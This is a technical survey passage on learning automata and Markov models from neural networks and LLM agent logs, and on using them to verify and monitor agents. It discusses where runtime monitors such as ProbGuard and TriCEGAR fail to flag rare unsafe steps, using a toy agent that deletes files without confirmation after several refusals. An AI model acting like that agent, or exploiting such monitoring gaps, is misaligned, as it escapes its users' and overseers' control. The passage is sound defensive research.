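The experiments used simple recurrent networks trained on the Tomita languages and on versions of these languages in which positive and negative numbers replace the two symbols. The resulting automata had one to four states and agreed with the networks on every test sequence. These figures correct those in the workshop version, which came from faulty code. Only the sign of each number matters in the numeric versions, so the experiments don't show how to choose the classes when the right ones are unknown.

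The automaton accepts every recorded run that the network accepted, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new runs. Merging can make the automaton accept sequences that the network rejects, and the automaton can also reject sequences that the network accepts. For example, if the largest number recorded on a transition was 9, the automaton can't follow that transition on an input of 9.5.

### Merging agent runs by their last activity

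Cho and colleagues use a much simpler merging rule for the logs of AI agents:

1. They turn each message into an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent calls, and build a prefix tree of the activity sequences.
2. They merge all nodes reached by the same activity.
3. They delete every merged transition that occurs exactly once in the log, unless it is the only one that leaves its state.

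The result has one state per activity plus an initial state. For example, in the sequence user, search, edit, search, execute, the two search nodes merge, which creates a loop between search and edit. Before the last step of the construction, the machine has a transition from one activity to another exactly when the second has directly followed the first somewhere in the log. Researchers in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs, call this a directly-follows graph. Cho and colleagues describe their construction as classical, but consider it new that agents use so few activities that the graph is small and informative.

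They applied it to twelve public datasets, building the machine from 80% of the runs and testing it on the other 20%. Replay fitness is the share of a run's steps that the machine can follow, averaged over runs. The last column gives the AUROC of a classifier that predicts failed runs from features based on the machine. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Three datasets have no usable labels for this.

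| Dataset | Agent's task | Runs | States | Replay fitness | Alergia's states | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Coding | 500 | 10 | 1.000 | 10 | 0.703 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 | 35 | 0.799 |
| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 | 149 | 0.903 |
| Mind2Web | Websites | 500 | 8 | 1.000 | 8 | – |
| AgentNet | Desktop | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 | 45 | 0.890 |
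| OSWorld | Desktop | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 | 31 | 0.774 |
| GUI-Odyssey | Phone apps | 7,735 | 7 | 1.000 | 24 | – |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 1.000 | 23 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 1.000 | 25 | 0.779 |
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 | 75 | 0.941 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 | 15 | 0.894 |
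| Who&When | Several agents | 184 | 9 | 1.000 | 12 | – |

Cho and colleagues also report that RPNI produced machines with 382 to 63,897 states. These sizes are weak evidence about RPNI itself. Without negative examples, nothing prevents a merge, so the algorithm that von Berg and Aichernig describe would end with a single state. The large machines come from Cho and colleagues' own implementation, which reached its 120-second time limit on most datasets.

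### The wrong four states

Cho and colleagues say that their method recovers the directly-follows graph of the recorded runs and not the machine that generated them. The deletion agent shows the difference. If its three outputs are the activities, merging by last activity produces four states:

| State | Next outputs in the machine | Next outputs of the real agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ack, refuse | ack, refuse |
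| ack | ack, run | ack, run |
| refuse | ack, refuse, run | ack or refuse after one or two refusals, ack or run after three |
| run | ack, refuse | ack, refuse |

The agent also has four behavioural states, but they don't match the machine's. The machine's start and run states are both q0, while its refuse state combines q1 and q2 with part of q3. Before filtering, the machine fits every log it was built from perfectly, but it also allows a deletion straight after a single refusal. If c and d are equally likely, run follows 1 in 14 refusals in a long log. The actual probability of run is zero after the first and second refusals and 1/2 after the third.

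The filter can remove the flaw. Suppose a log has 1,000 runs of ten messages each, and the only unconfirmed deletion is at the fourth message of one run. The filter deletes the transition from refuse to run because it occurs only once and the refuse state has other transitions. The remaining machine allows the same output sequences as the designer's two-state machine. It can follow only three of the ten steps in the run with the breach, but the average replay fitness over the log falls only to 0.9993. Cho and colleagues use the filter to remove one-off digressions, but anyone looking for unsafe behaviour should inspect the deleted transitions.

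### How many runs are enough?

Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the number of runs needed. Suppose the complete directly-follows graph has r transitions, and each occurs in a random run with probability at least p. As with random sampling for counterexamples, N independent runs miss a particular transition with probability at most e^(−Np). They therefore miss at least one of the r transitions with probability at most r·e^(−Np), which is at most δ if

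N ≥ ln(r/δ)/p.

For SWE-agent, they use r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, which gives N ≈ 693.

The proof counts a transition as found after one occurrence, but the filter usually deletes transitions that occur only once. If every transition must appear in at least two runs, the same reasoning with 693 runs limits the probability of missing one only to about 39%, and lowering that limit to 5% takes about 920 runs. The value of p may also be too high, since rare commands kept appearing in the SWE-agent data until about 1,200 runs. More data can't restore the lost history, and on the deletion agent the method converges to the wrong four states.

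### Replay fitness, precision and lost history

High replay fitness is easy to achieve, because a single-state machine that allows everything scores 1.000. EDSM, a variant of RPNI that prioritizes the merges with the most evidence, produced this machine because it lacked negative examples. Cho and colleagues therefore also measured precision, the share of invalid runs that a machine rejects. Their machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled real runs. They also rejected 77% to 100% of runs with one activity substituted and 61% to 98% of runs with one activity left out.

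These results show that the machines capture real constraints. In the airline dataset, for example, the agent can't call a tool right after its own message to the user, because the user has to reply first. But random sequences are an easy test. The SWE-agent machine allows only about 9% of possible pairs of activities, and runs average 87 steps, so a random sequence of that length almost certainly contains a forbidden pair.

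A machine of this kind checks only pairs of neighbouring activities, so it can accept a false run if all its pairs are valid, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the deletion agent outputs the sequence `refuse, refuse, refuse, run`. Moving `run` to an earlier position gives three sequences that the agent can't produce, but the last-activity machine rejects only the one that starts with `run`.

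For real agents, earlier steps also help predict the next one, though less than the latest step does. In the SWE-agent data, the uncertainty about the next activity is 2.16 bits without any context. It falls to 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two, but adding a third barely lowers it further. These are averages, so an earlier step could still matter a great deal in a few rare situations.

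An older method, k-Tails, keeps more history by merging nodes only if they have the same possible continuations of length k. With a complete log of the deletion agent's outputs, k = 3 would separate states with different numbers of refusals. But in an incomplete log, two equivalent nodes often have different recorded continuations, so k-Tails keeps many unnecessary states. On the airline dataset, it produced 732 states at k = 2, and its replay fitness on new runs was only 0.773.

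### Four language models and failure prediction

The three tau2-bench datasets contain runs of four language models on the same tasks: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A machine built from all four models' runs has a replay fitness of 1.000 on each model. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the machine more than the language model does. But a score close to 1 is expected, because the combined log already includes nearly every transition that any of the four models uses. Building the machine from one model's runs and testing it on another's is more informative. In that test, average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. These scores still support the claim, although the models don't all use exactly the same transitions.

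Replay fitness itself predicts failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. The classifier instead uses how often a run visits each state, the message lengths and error counts in each state, and how unusual the transitions are. Some of these features come from the messages, not the machine. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, features of the activity sequence alone reached 0.793, and per-state features, which include message content, reached 0.813.

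Cho and colleagues also tested a simple monitor that flags a run in progress, mainly when the run revisits the same states too often. On SWE-agent, it flagged runs 32% of the way through on average, and 85.9% of the flagged runs failed. However, 84.3% of all runs in that dataset fail, so flagging every run would be almost as precise and would miss no failures.

Having few states helps with predicting failures, because each state then has more data. When Cho and colleagues used Alergia's machines with the same features and classifier, the predictions were worse on eight of nine datasets. They also count Alergia's extra states as a disadvantage, but such states can hold history that last-activity merging loses. In the type of Markov chain they had Alergia learn, each state has a single output, so a correct model of the deletion agent needs six states instead of four. The two extra states let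 the model distinguish one, two and three refusals.

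## Markov models of language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes free text and calls tools with arguments that rarely repeat, so a person or a program has to sort the text and calls into a finite set of symbols or states before learning can start. Most work on these agents then fits a Markov chain, which is accurate only if the current state includes everything in the past that affects what happens next.

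### Turning messages and tool calls into symbols

The simplest symbol is the name of the tool that the agent calls, which Cho and colleagues use in their activity models. The tools' designers then determine which actions the model can distinguish, usually without a behavioural model in mind. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks agent runs against policies, gives the example of reading a file, which an agent might do by running a shell command, calling a dedicated tool or making a request that also does other things. A model based on raw names would split the counts for this action across three symbols. It would also give a shell command that reads a file the same symbol as one that deletes it. VIGIL therefore converts every call into a typed event, such as reading a file, before checking anything.

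Developers can also write the event types by hand. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) uses six types to check agents against European data protection law: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. These types would suit the deletion agent, but someone has to decide whether a reply like "fine, whatever" counts as consent. A rule that is too strict or too generous makes permitted deletions look like violations in the learned model, or violations look permitted.

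A predicate is a yes-or-no question about the agent's situation, such as whether the user has confirmed. Each combination of answers to n predicates is a state, so there are at most 2^n states. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses hand-written rules of this general kind. It watches an agent's inputs and outputs, turns them into events, and learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs. The developer has to revise the rules whenever the agent's tools or memory format change.

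A small rate of labelling errors can distort a model of rare behaviour. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of the deletion agent's refusals as deletions and makes no other mistakes. If c and d are equally likely, 60 messages contain on average 14 refusals and one unconfirmed deletion. The labelled data then contain an average of 2.4 unconfirmed deletions, 1.4 of them false, and the learned model allows a deletion after a single refusal.

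Using several classifiers helps less if they make the same mistakes. If two classifiers each miss 10% of violations, 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 10% do when they fail on the same messages. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate upper limits on the probability of a policy violation that hold however such errors are correlated.

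### Decision trees learned from logs

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces AgentGuard's hand-written states with a decision tree. At each tool call, TriCEGAR records a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of steps so far or whether the software tests have passed. The tree sorts the snapshots by yes-or-no questions, and each leaf becomes a state. At each branch, the algorithm uses the log to pick the question that most reduces uncertainty about the agent's next action. It stops when no question reduces that uncertainty by more than a set minimum. The developer still chooses which variables to record, and TriCEGAR doesn't yet support questions about the meaning of text.

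Suppose the deletion agent's snapshots include the program's two variables, and c and d are equally likely. The tree first splits the snapshots by whether the user has confirmed, which removes 0.41 bits of uncertainty about the next output. It then splits the unconfirmed snapshots by whether there have been more than two refusals, which removes another 0.18 bits. No further split reduces this uncertainty, so the tree has three leaves.

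This tree identifies the dangerous state but does not track the number of refusals that leads to it. It puts snapshots with zero, one and two refusals in the same leaf because their next output depends on the input in the same way. In the learned model, a request from this leaf leads to the dangerous state with probability 1/7, but the real probability is 0 after zero or one refusal and 1 after two. Snapshots in the same behavioural state must agree on every continuation, whereas the tree compares only the next action.

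The tree may not branch on rare behaviour at all. If the agent gives in after k = 10 refusals, the question that isolates the dangerous state reduces uncertainty by only 0.003 bits, so a tree that requires at least 0.01 bits per split would stop growing before using that question.

Koohestani and colleagues plan to correct such errors by splitting a leaf when the model checker finds a counterexample that the log doesn't support, but have not implemented this step. They tested the current version on a simple agent that reads and writes files, with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 runs containing anomalies. TriCEGAR detected runs of unusual length and runs with unusual proportions of reading and writing. It also raised many false alarms about the proportions, which Koohestani and colleagues attribute to states that are too general.

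The resulting Markov decision process does not specify which tool the agent chooses. Its minimum probability of failure is therefore the probability when the agent always makes the safest choice in the log. An alarm based on this minimum would never go off for the deletion agent, because every state has a recorded output that avoids an unconfirmed deletion.

### ATLAS: categories proposed by a language model

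In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues let a language model choose the symbols. They studied a penetration-testing agent, which looks for security weaknesses, on 12 deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. They ran it 20 times on each machine, for up to 20 turns per run, and then used the agent's own language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to label the runs in three stages:

1. The language model reads interactions from all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the machine's responses. A response category describes how useful the response was and what it was about.
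2. It merges categories that mean the same thing.
3. It goes through each run and assigns one action category and one response category to every interaction.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues then use Alergia to learn one Markov chain per machine from the labelled runs. Each state has a pair of categories. In one chain, after finding the decisive information, the agent finished its task immediately in 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. The chains for two of the machines had 57 and 41 states. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduce each to seven states for explanation, keeping only the paths to success in one and the most likely transitions in the other. They warn that merging loops into single states can hide an important step.

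If the language model gives one action two names, the learned chain contains a distinction that the agent doesn't make. If it gives two different actions the same name, Alergia can separate them only if what follows them in the recorded runs differs enough. In the third stage, the language model sees the whole run, so it might also label a response as useful because the agent later succeeded with it. The chain would then seem to predict success from information that wasn't available at the time.

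The transfer test used the chains to help smaller language models with the same 12 machines. Each model made five attempts per machine, or 60 in total. In three of the modes, the model received written advice before it started. In the dynamic mode, a program tracked the agent's position in the chain and suggested one action at a time.

| Help from the learned chain | Ministral 8B: successful runs of 60 | Ministral 14B: successful runs of 60 |
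|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common successful path | 1 | 7 |
| Short strategy | 5 | 7 |
| Detailed guide | 5 | 13 |
| Dynamic suggestions | 17 | 23 |

The 8B model's 17 successes came from only four machines. It made five attempts on each machine, succeeding in 17 of 20 attempts on these four and in none of the other 40. The evidence is therefore closer to four independent successes than to 17. The chains also came from runs on the same machines, so the test doesn't show that a strategy transfers to a new machine.

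It is also unclear how much the chain's structure contributed, because ATLAS stores common commands from the original runs alongside the chain, and its dynamic mode detects repetition and dead ends. Comparing ATLAS with a replay of one successful run would show whether the learned states add anything. Even if the chain is a useful guide, it may be a poor model of the original agent, because a small model can benefit from a good route without information about how often the original agent took it.

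### ProbGuard: predicting the chance of staying safe

*ProbGuard* (2025, revised 2026), by Wang, Wei, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, uses a Markov chain to warn of violations before they happen. The 2025 version called the system *Pro2Guard*. ProbGuard takes its predicates from domain experts' definitions of what is unsafe. For example, a rule against leaving the kitchen for too long while the stove is on needs three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

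The experts also exclude impossible transitions. If the log contains n_i departures from state i, of which n_ij led to j, and k_i transitions from i are possible, ProbGuard estimates

P(i, j) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i).

The extra 1 keeps a possible transition from getting probability zero just because the log doesn't contain it. This correction is large when there is little data. For example, if a state has ten recorded departures and four possible transitions, each transition missing from the log gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%.

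While the agent runs, ProbGuard works out the agent's current state and uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. These figures add up to 100%, so the table is based on the assumption that every other run ended with neither a violation nor a completed task. The last two columns show the average results expected if a monitor halted the same share of runs at random.

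| Monitor | Unsafe (%) | Completed (%) | Unsafe with random halting (%) | Completed with random halting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 | 31.7 | 46.4 |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 | 25.4 | 37.1 |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 | – | – |

The monitor is better than chance at choosing which runs to halt, but much of the improvement in safety comes from halting so many. Warnings preserve far more of the completed tasks than halting does. Wang and Wei don't compare the warnings with a fixed safety reminder in every prompt, so how much the Markov chain contributes is unknown.

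The warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% relative to no monitoring. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, cites this figure when it calls runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but it gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty of evidence because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. It also describes a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

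Wang and Wei's second test used the Apollo driving simulator, whose driver combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard predicted every collision and traffic-rule violation in seven scenarios. With the threshold θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe runs and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, at which ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

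### ProbGuard's PAC bound

ProbGuard's PAC guarantee concerns the predicted probability of staying safe. With confidence 1 − δ, this prediction differs from the true value by at most ε. A sufficient condition, which ProbGuard takes from a 2020 paper by Bazille and colleagues, is that every state i has at least this many recorded departures:

n_i ≥ (1.1·B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [1/4 − (m − 2ε/3)²]

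Here |S| is the number of states, and m is the largest distance between 1/2 and any estimated transition probability out of i. B measures how much small errors in the transition probabilities can change the predicted probability of a long-term outcome. Suppose a system stays in one state with probability 0.998 and goes to a safe end or an unsafe end with probability 0.001 each. The probability that it ends unsafely is 1/2. If we estimate the probability of the unsafe transition as 0.002, the predicted probability of an unsafe end rises to 2/3, so an error of 0.001 in the transition probability causes an error of 0.167 in the prediction.

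The driving simulator behaves much like this, because some of its states repeat more than 99.9% of the time. B is between 10 million and 100 million there, and the bound grows with its square. Wang and Wei therefore drop the smoothing term for the driving tasks and accept a weaker guarantee, which covers only the one property that the monitor checks. It also treats transitions that the log doesn't contain as impossible. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they give these sample sizes:

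| Domain | Guarantee | B | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | All properties that the bound covers | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 per task |
| Driving | One property | 10 million to 100 million with smoothing | 185 to 1,016 | 30 per scenario |

Wang and Wei say that 30 runs per driving scenario are well below what formal certification needs, and that they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data. Even the weaker guarantee would take 6 to 34 times as many runs. The upper figure for household tasks, 100,000 runs, may be too low. With B = 481, the formula requires at least 15 million departures from every state, so each run would have to leave every state 150 times.

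The guarantee also depends on how Wang and Wei collect the runs. By default, ProbGuard samples inputs uniformly, and the result applies to real users only if their inputs follow the same distribution. Most importantly, the proof assumes that the agent's behaviour follows a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang and Wei state that the guarantee doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction.

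### When the state leaves out the refusal count

The deletion agent from the earlier model-checking example shows how large such errors can be. After each refusal, the user confirms or asks again with equal probability, and one run in eight ends with an unconfirmed deletion at the fourth request.

Suppose the model's state records only whether the user has confirmed. A run contains 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 15/8 unconfirmed requests on average. Of these, 1/15 lead to an unconfirmed deletion, 7/15 to a confirmation and 7/15 to another unconfirmed request. The Markov chain therefore predicts an eventual unconfirmed deletion from the unconfirmed state with probability (1/15) / (1/15 + 7/15) = 1/8.

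This is correct at the first request, but the chain gives the same answer at every later one:

| Refusals so far | True risk (%) | State is "confirmed or not" (%) | State includes the last two requests (%) | State includes the last three requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

A monitor based only on whether a request has been confirmed assigns every unconfirmed request the same 87.5% chance of staying safe, so no threshold can separate a user's first request from the fourth. A threshold of 0.9 triggers an alarm at the first request in every run, while a threshold of 0.85 never triggers one, even when the next step is certain to be an unconfirmed deletion.

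More data make the estimates of 1/15 and 7/15 more precise but don't change the prediction. We can't detect the error from the overall failure rate, because a chain fitted by counting transitions in complete runs, without smoothing, exactly reproduces the share of those runs that failed, whichever states we choose. To detect it, we have to compare predictions with outcomes after different histories.

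### Keeping more history

For this agent, a chain with a separate state for each refusal count reproduces the true risks exactly, but the developer has to know that refusals matter. Keeping the last few symbols in the state is more general, as the table shows, but the number of possible states grows quickly. An agent with 25 activities has 625 possible pairs of activities and 15,625 possible triples.

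Finer states also require more runs, because ProbGuard's bound depends on observing enough departures from each state. Only one run in eight reaches the deletion agent's most dangerous state. With k = 10, only one run in 1,024 would reach it, so collecting 100 departures would take about 100,000 runs.

ProbGuard includes some history for traffic rules with deadlines. One rule requires a car to stop within ten seconds of approaching a yellow light, or 100 simulator steps. ProbGuard combines the learned chain with a countdown that has 103 states: one for no pending deadline, 101 for the remaining steps and one for a violation. The countdown tracks the rule, but the car's transition probabilities still come from the original chain, so if the car is in the same original state after one second and after nine, the model gives it the same chance of stopping in the next step. A similar addition to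 the deletion agent's model could track whether a deletion had permission, but the chain would still need the refusal count to predict when the agent gives in.

State merging can infer the necessary history from the log. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that Alergia can infer hidden states even when the labels alone don't form a Markov chain. This requires more data. With α = 0.05, Alergia's test can't separate two nodes with seven or fewer visits each, because its threshold is then above 1, the largest possible difference between two frequencies. After the first few steps, many nodes in a tree of 20 runs probably have that few visits. At this setting, the size of ATLAS's models would therefore depend more on the number of different labels than on hidden states that Alergia has found.

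### Testing the Markov assumption

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) propose testing a Markov chain before using it. Their system, TraceToChain (also called Trace2Chain), describes each step of a run by features the developer chooses, such as the type of tool and any error code, or by a numerical representation of the text. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps into states, and the system adds two final states for success and failure.

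The chain gives the probability of success within d steps. If Q contains the transition probabilities between the intermediate states, r the probabilities of going directly to success, and a the starting distribution, this probability is

R(d) = a · (I − Q^d) · (I − Q)⁻¹ · r.

For the deletion agent with the state "confirmed or not", we can count a confirmation as success, since the deletion is then legitimate. Q and r are both 7/15, so R(d) = (1 − (7/15)^d) · 7/8. The model gives the correct probability of eventual success, 7/8, but it predicts success within three requests in 79% of runs, while the true figure is 87.5%.

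TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The first, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the predicted and observed times to success. The second compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a better fit but penalises extra parameters.

Tran-Truong and Le checked the tests on artificial data. On 30 datasets of 300 runs each from a first-order chain, TraceToChain accepted the chain every time. On 15 datasets from a second-order process, the timing test never detected the second-order dependence, while the AIC test rejected the first-order chain every time. In the main experiment, the predicted probability of success differed from the observed one by at most 0.053 on new runs. These runs also came from artificial Markov chains, however, so the experiment shows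 only that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists. Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that it doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

The AIC test would detect the deletion agent's refusal count quickly if k = 3. The second-order chain needs two extra parameters if the test treats the first request separately, and its better fit outweighs the penalty for them after about 20 runs on average. With k = 10, this takes about 3,000 runs, which contain only about three unconfirmed deletions. The test is therefore weakest for rare failures, where a wrong prediction may matter most. Rejecting the first-order chain also doesn't show what the model is missing. The second-order chain selected for k = 3 still gives a risk of 25% when the deletion is certain.

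The AIC test cannot detect some kinds of dependence on the past. For example, an agent might choose its first three actions at random and then always repeat what it did three steps earlier. Its last three actions predict the next one perfectly, but the last one or two do not help. A second-order chain therefore fits no better than a first-order chain, however many runs there are.

Combining runs from different tasks can create another hidden state, the difficulty of the task. If an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, its average success rate is 50%. A chain that treats repeated attempts as independent predicts that five attempts at the same task all succeed with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%, but the real figure is 50%. Tran-Truong and Le recommend checking for such gaps, which can reveal that the runs shouldn't share one chain. Fitting a separate chain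 to each task removes the gap but leaves less data for each chain.

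## What each route can certify

A model checker can prove that the designer's two-state machine never deletes a file without confirmation. The proof is correct, yet the real deletion agent still deletes a file at the fourth unconfirmed request. To get from "the model satisfies the property" to "the system satisfies the property", we need a premise that connects the two. A certificate is a statement about the system that follows from the model and such premises. There are five main kinds of result:

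1. A sound over-approximation is a model that contains every run of the system. If no run of the model breaks a rule, no run of the system does.
2. Exact equivalence under a bound means that model and system respond identically to every input sequence, provided that the system has no more than a stated number of behavioural states.
3. A PAC statement limits how often the system breaks the rule on inputs from a stated distribution, provided that the tests were independent samples from that distribution.
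4. Measured fidelity is the share of test cases on which model and system agree. It supports a conclusion about new cases only if they resemble the test data.
5. A replayed counterexample is an input sequence on which the system itself has broken the rule. It needs no premise about the model, which only suggested what to try.

Developers can also avoid the gap by deploying the checked model in place of the network, as with extracted controllers.

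### Simulation

The usual way to prove that a model is a sound over-approximation is to find a simulation relation, which pairs system states with model states. The two initial states must form a pair. From any pair, the model must be able to match each step the system can take with a step that has the same input and output, and the two new states must also form a pair. Every run of the system, however long, then has a matching run of the model. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) constructs such a relation between a robot steered by a neural network and a finite set of abstract states, then checks the safety rule on the abstract states.

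For the deletion agent, we can try to pair every unconfirmed state with the designer's "not confirmed" state and (yes, 0) with "confirmed". The pairing works for every row of the agent's table except (no, 3), where the agent responds to d with run but the designer's machine can only refuse.

Suppose a developer removes the rule that makes the agent give in. The repaired agent refuses every unconfirmed request and counts its refusals without limit, so it has infinitely many program states and they can't all be listed. But the same pairing now works for every one of them. The designer's machine is therefore a sound model of the repaired agent, and the agent never deletes without confirmation, however long it runs.

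Safety transfers from an over-approximation to the system, but *Neural Abstractions* (2023) points out that an unsafe over-approximation doesn't imply an unsafe system. A machine that can produce any output at every step also simulates the repaired agent, but it allows unconfirmed deletions, so it can't show whether the agent makes them. An over-approximation also can't show that the agent ever carries out a confirmed request, because the agent may never follow a run that the model permits.

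If transitions have probabilities, the result is a bound on the probability that the system meets a requirement. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a probabilistic simulation relation to derive a controller from the abstract model. Under that controller, the real system is at least as likely to meet the requirement as the abstract model is.

### Calculating transitions for whole regions

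An over-approximation of a recurrent network must account for every state vector in a region, including those that no recorded run has reached. Abstract interpretation is a general method for doing this. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) gives the soundness condition that everything the real system can reach from a region in one step must lie within the successors the model gives for that region.

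The simplest version uses intervals. In the small network that imitates the flawed agent, each refusal raises one number in the state vector by 1/3. Suppose we divide the unconfirmed vectors into those where this number is at most 1/2 and those where it is larger. A refusal moves the lower region's interval from [0, 1/2] to [1/3, 5/6], which overlaps both regions, so the model needs a transition to each. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) applies the same rule to an environment controlled by a trained network, adding a transition to every abstract state that the calculated box overlaps.

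The upper region includes the value 1, at which the agent deletes, so the model also needs a transition for the deletion. The model therefore contains the real violation after dddd. It also contains a violation after dd that the agent cannot commit, because the first d can lead to the upper region and the second can produce run. Smaller regions would remove this false alarm.

Clustering sampled activations gives no such guarantee. Each recorded transition shows only where one vector went, and other transitions may be missing because no recorded run took them. If no recorded run has four unconfirmed requests in a row, the extracted machine has no transition for the deletion and passes the check. The majority vote in the classic procedure can even discard an unsafe transition that was recorded.

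Yang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transition System Abstraction Framework for Neural Network Dynamical System Models*, use recorded runs to choose the regions and a reachability tool to calculate which regions can be reached from each one. Because the samples only determine where the boundaries go, a poor sample makes the model coarser but doesn't remove real transitions, as long as the system stays within the analysed range.

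However, Yang and colleagues then remove some self-loops, the transitions from a region to itself. A self-loop lets the model stay in a region forever, so a check that the system eventually leaves can fail even if the real system leaves within a few steps. They use how long recorded runs stayed in the region to justify removing the loop. Without it, the model has to leave the region at once, although the system may stay for several steps, so the model no longer contains every run of the system.

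Models built entirely from samples can still have a PAC guarantee. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) bounds the probability of seeing a behaviour that the model lacks. The method needs independent samples, and steps from the same run aren't independent, so 1,000 runs of 50 steps count as 1,000 samples, not 50,000. *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024) criticises earlier work for joining separately sampled steps into longer runs, which violates the assumptions behind its PAC bound. Extracted machines join recorded transitions similarly, so a guarantee about single transitions would not cover their runs. Even with a valid PAC guarantee, such a model may be wrong on a small part of the state space, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

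### How far bounds on recurrent networks reach

Interval bounds can also prove properties of a recurrent network without producing a finite-state model. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) replaces each memory unit with an ordinary input whose value must lie within limits that depend on the time step. It then passes the resulting memoryless network to an existing verification tool.

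The example network has a single memory unit. At each step it adds the input, a number between −3 and 3, to its memory and sets negative totals to zero. The task is to determine whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The proposed upper limit on the memory before step t is 3(t − 1). This holds at the start, when the memory is 0. If it holds before step t, the new total is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds before the next step. The output is therefore at most 15 after five steps.

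Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks that identify speakers, each with about 220 neurons and at most eight memory units per layer. They asked whether changing every input value by up to 0.01 could put the second-ranked speaker ahead of the first. The method proved that it couldn't in 1,919 of 2,850 cases and was inconclusive in the other 931. It did worse on longer sequences because the limits grow with every step, while the real values usually don't. On a smaller network with 180 steps, it took 2.5 seconds, while an older tool that copies the network for every step had not finished after 24 hours.

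*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) aims to reduce the looseness. The graph of a ReLU unit bends at zero, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. If the unit's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09, these lines allow an output as high as 0.028 at input 0, where the real output is 0. This error carries into the next time step. Lin and Hong split the interval at zero, which makes the calculation for that unit exact in both halves, and the network is robust if both halves pass. Splitting verified more inputs in their experiments, but every further split can double the number of cases. The result is "Unknown" when no useful split remains or the search reaches its depth limit.

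### Learning only the violations

Checking whether a network obeys one rule doesn't require a model of everything the network does. *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) uses L* to learn only the strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids. It answers membership queries by running the network and a program that checks the rule, and returns yes only if the string is a violation. It answers equivalence queries by random sampling.

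If the learned machine accepts no strings and passes the sampling test, then with confidence 1 − δ, a string drawn from the sampling distribution is a violation with probability at most ε. If the machine accepts any string, the network has definitely broken the rule, because L* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has returned yes. The string from that query is a real violation, but other strings the machine accepts may not be.

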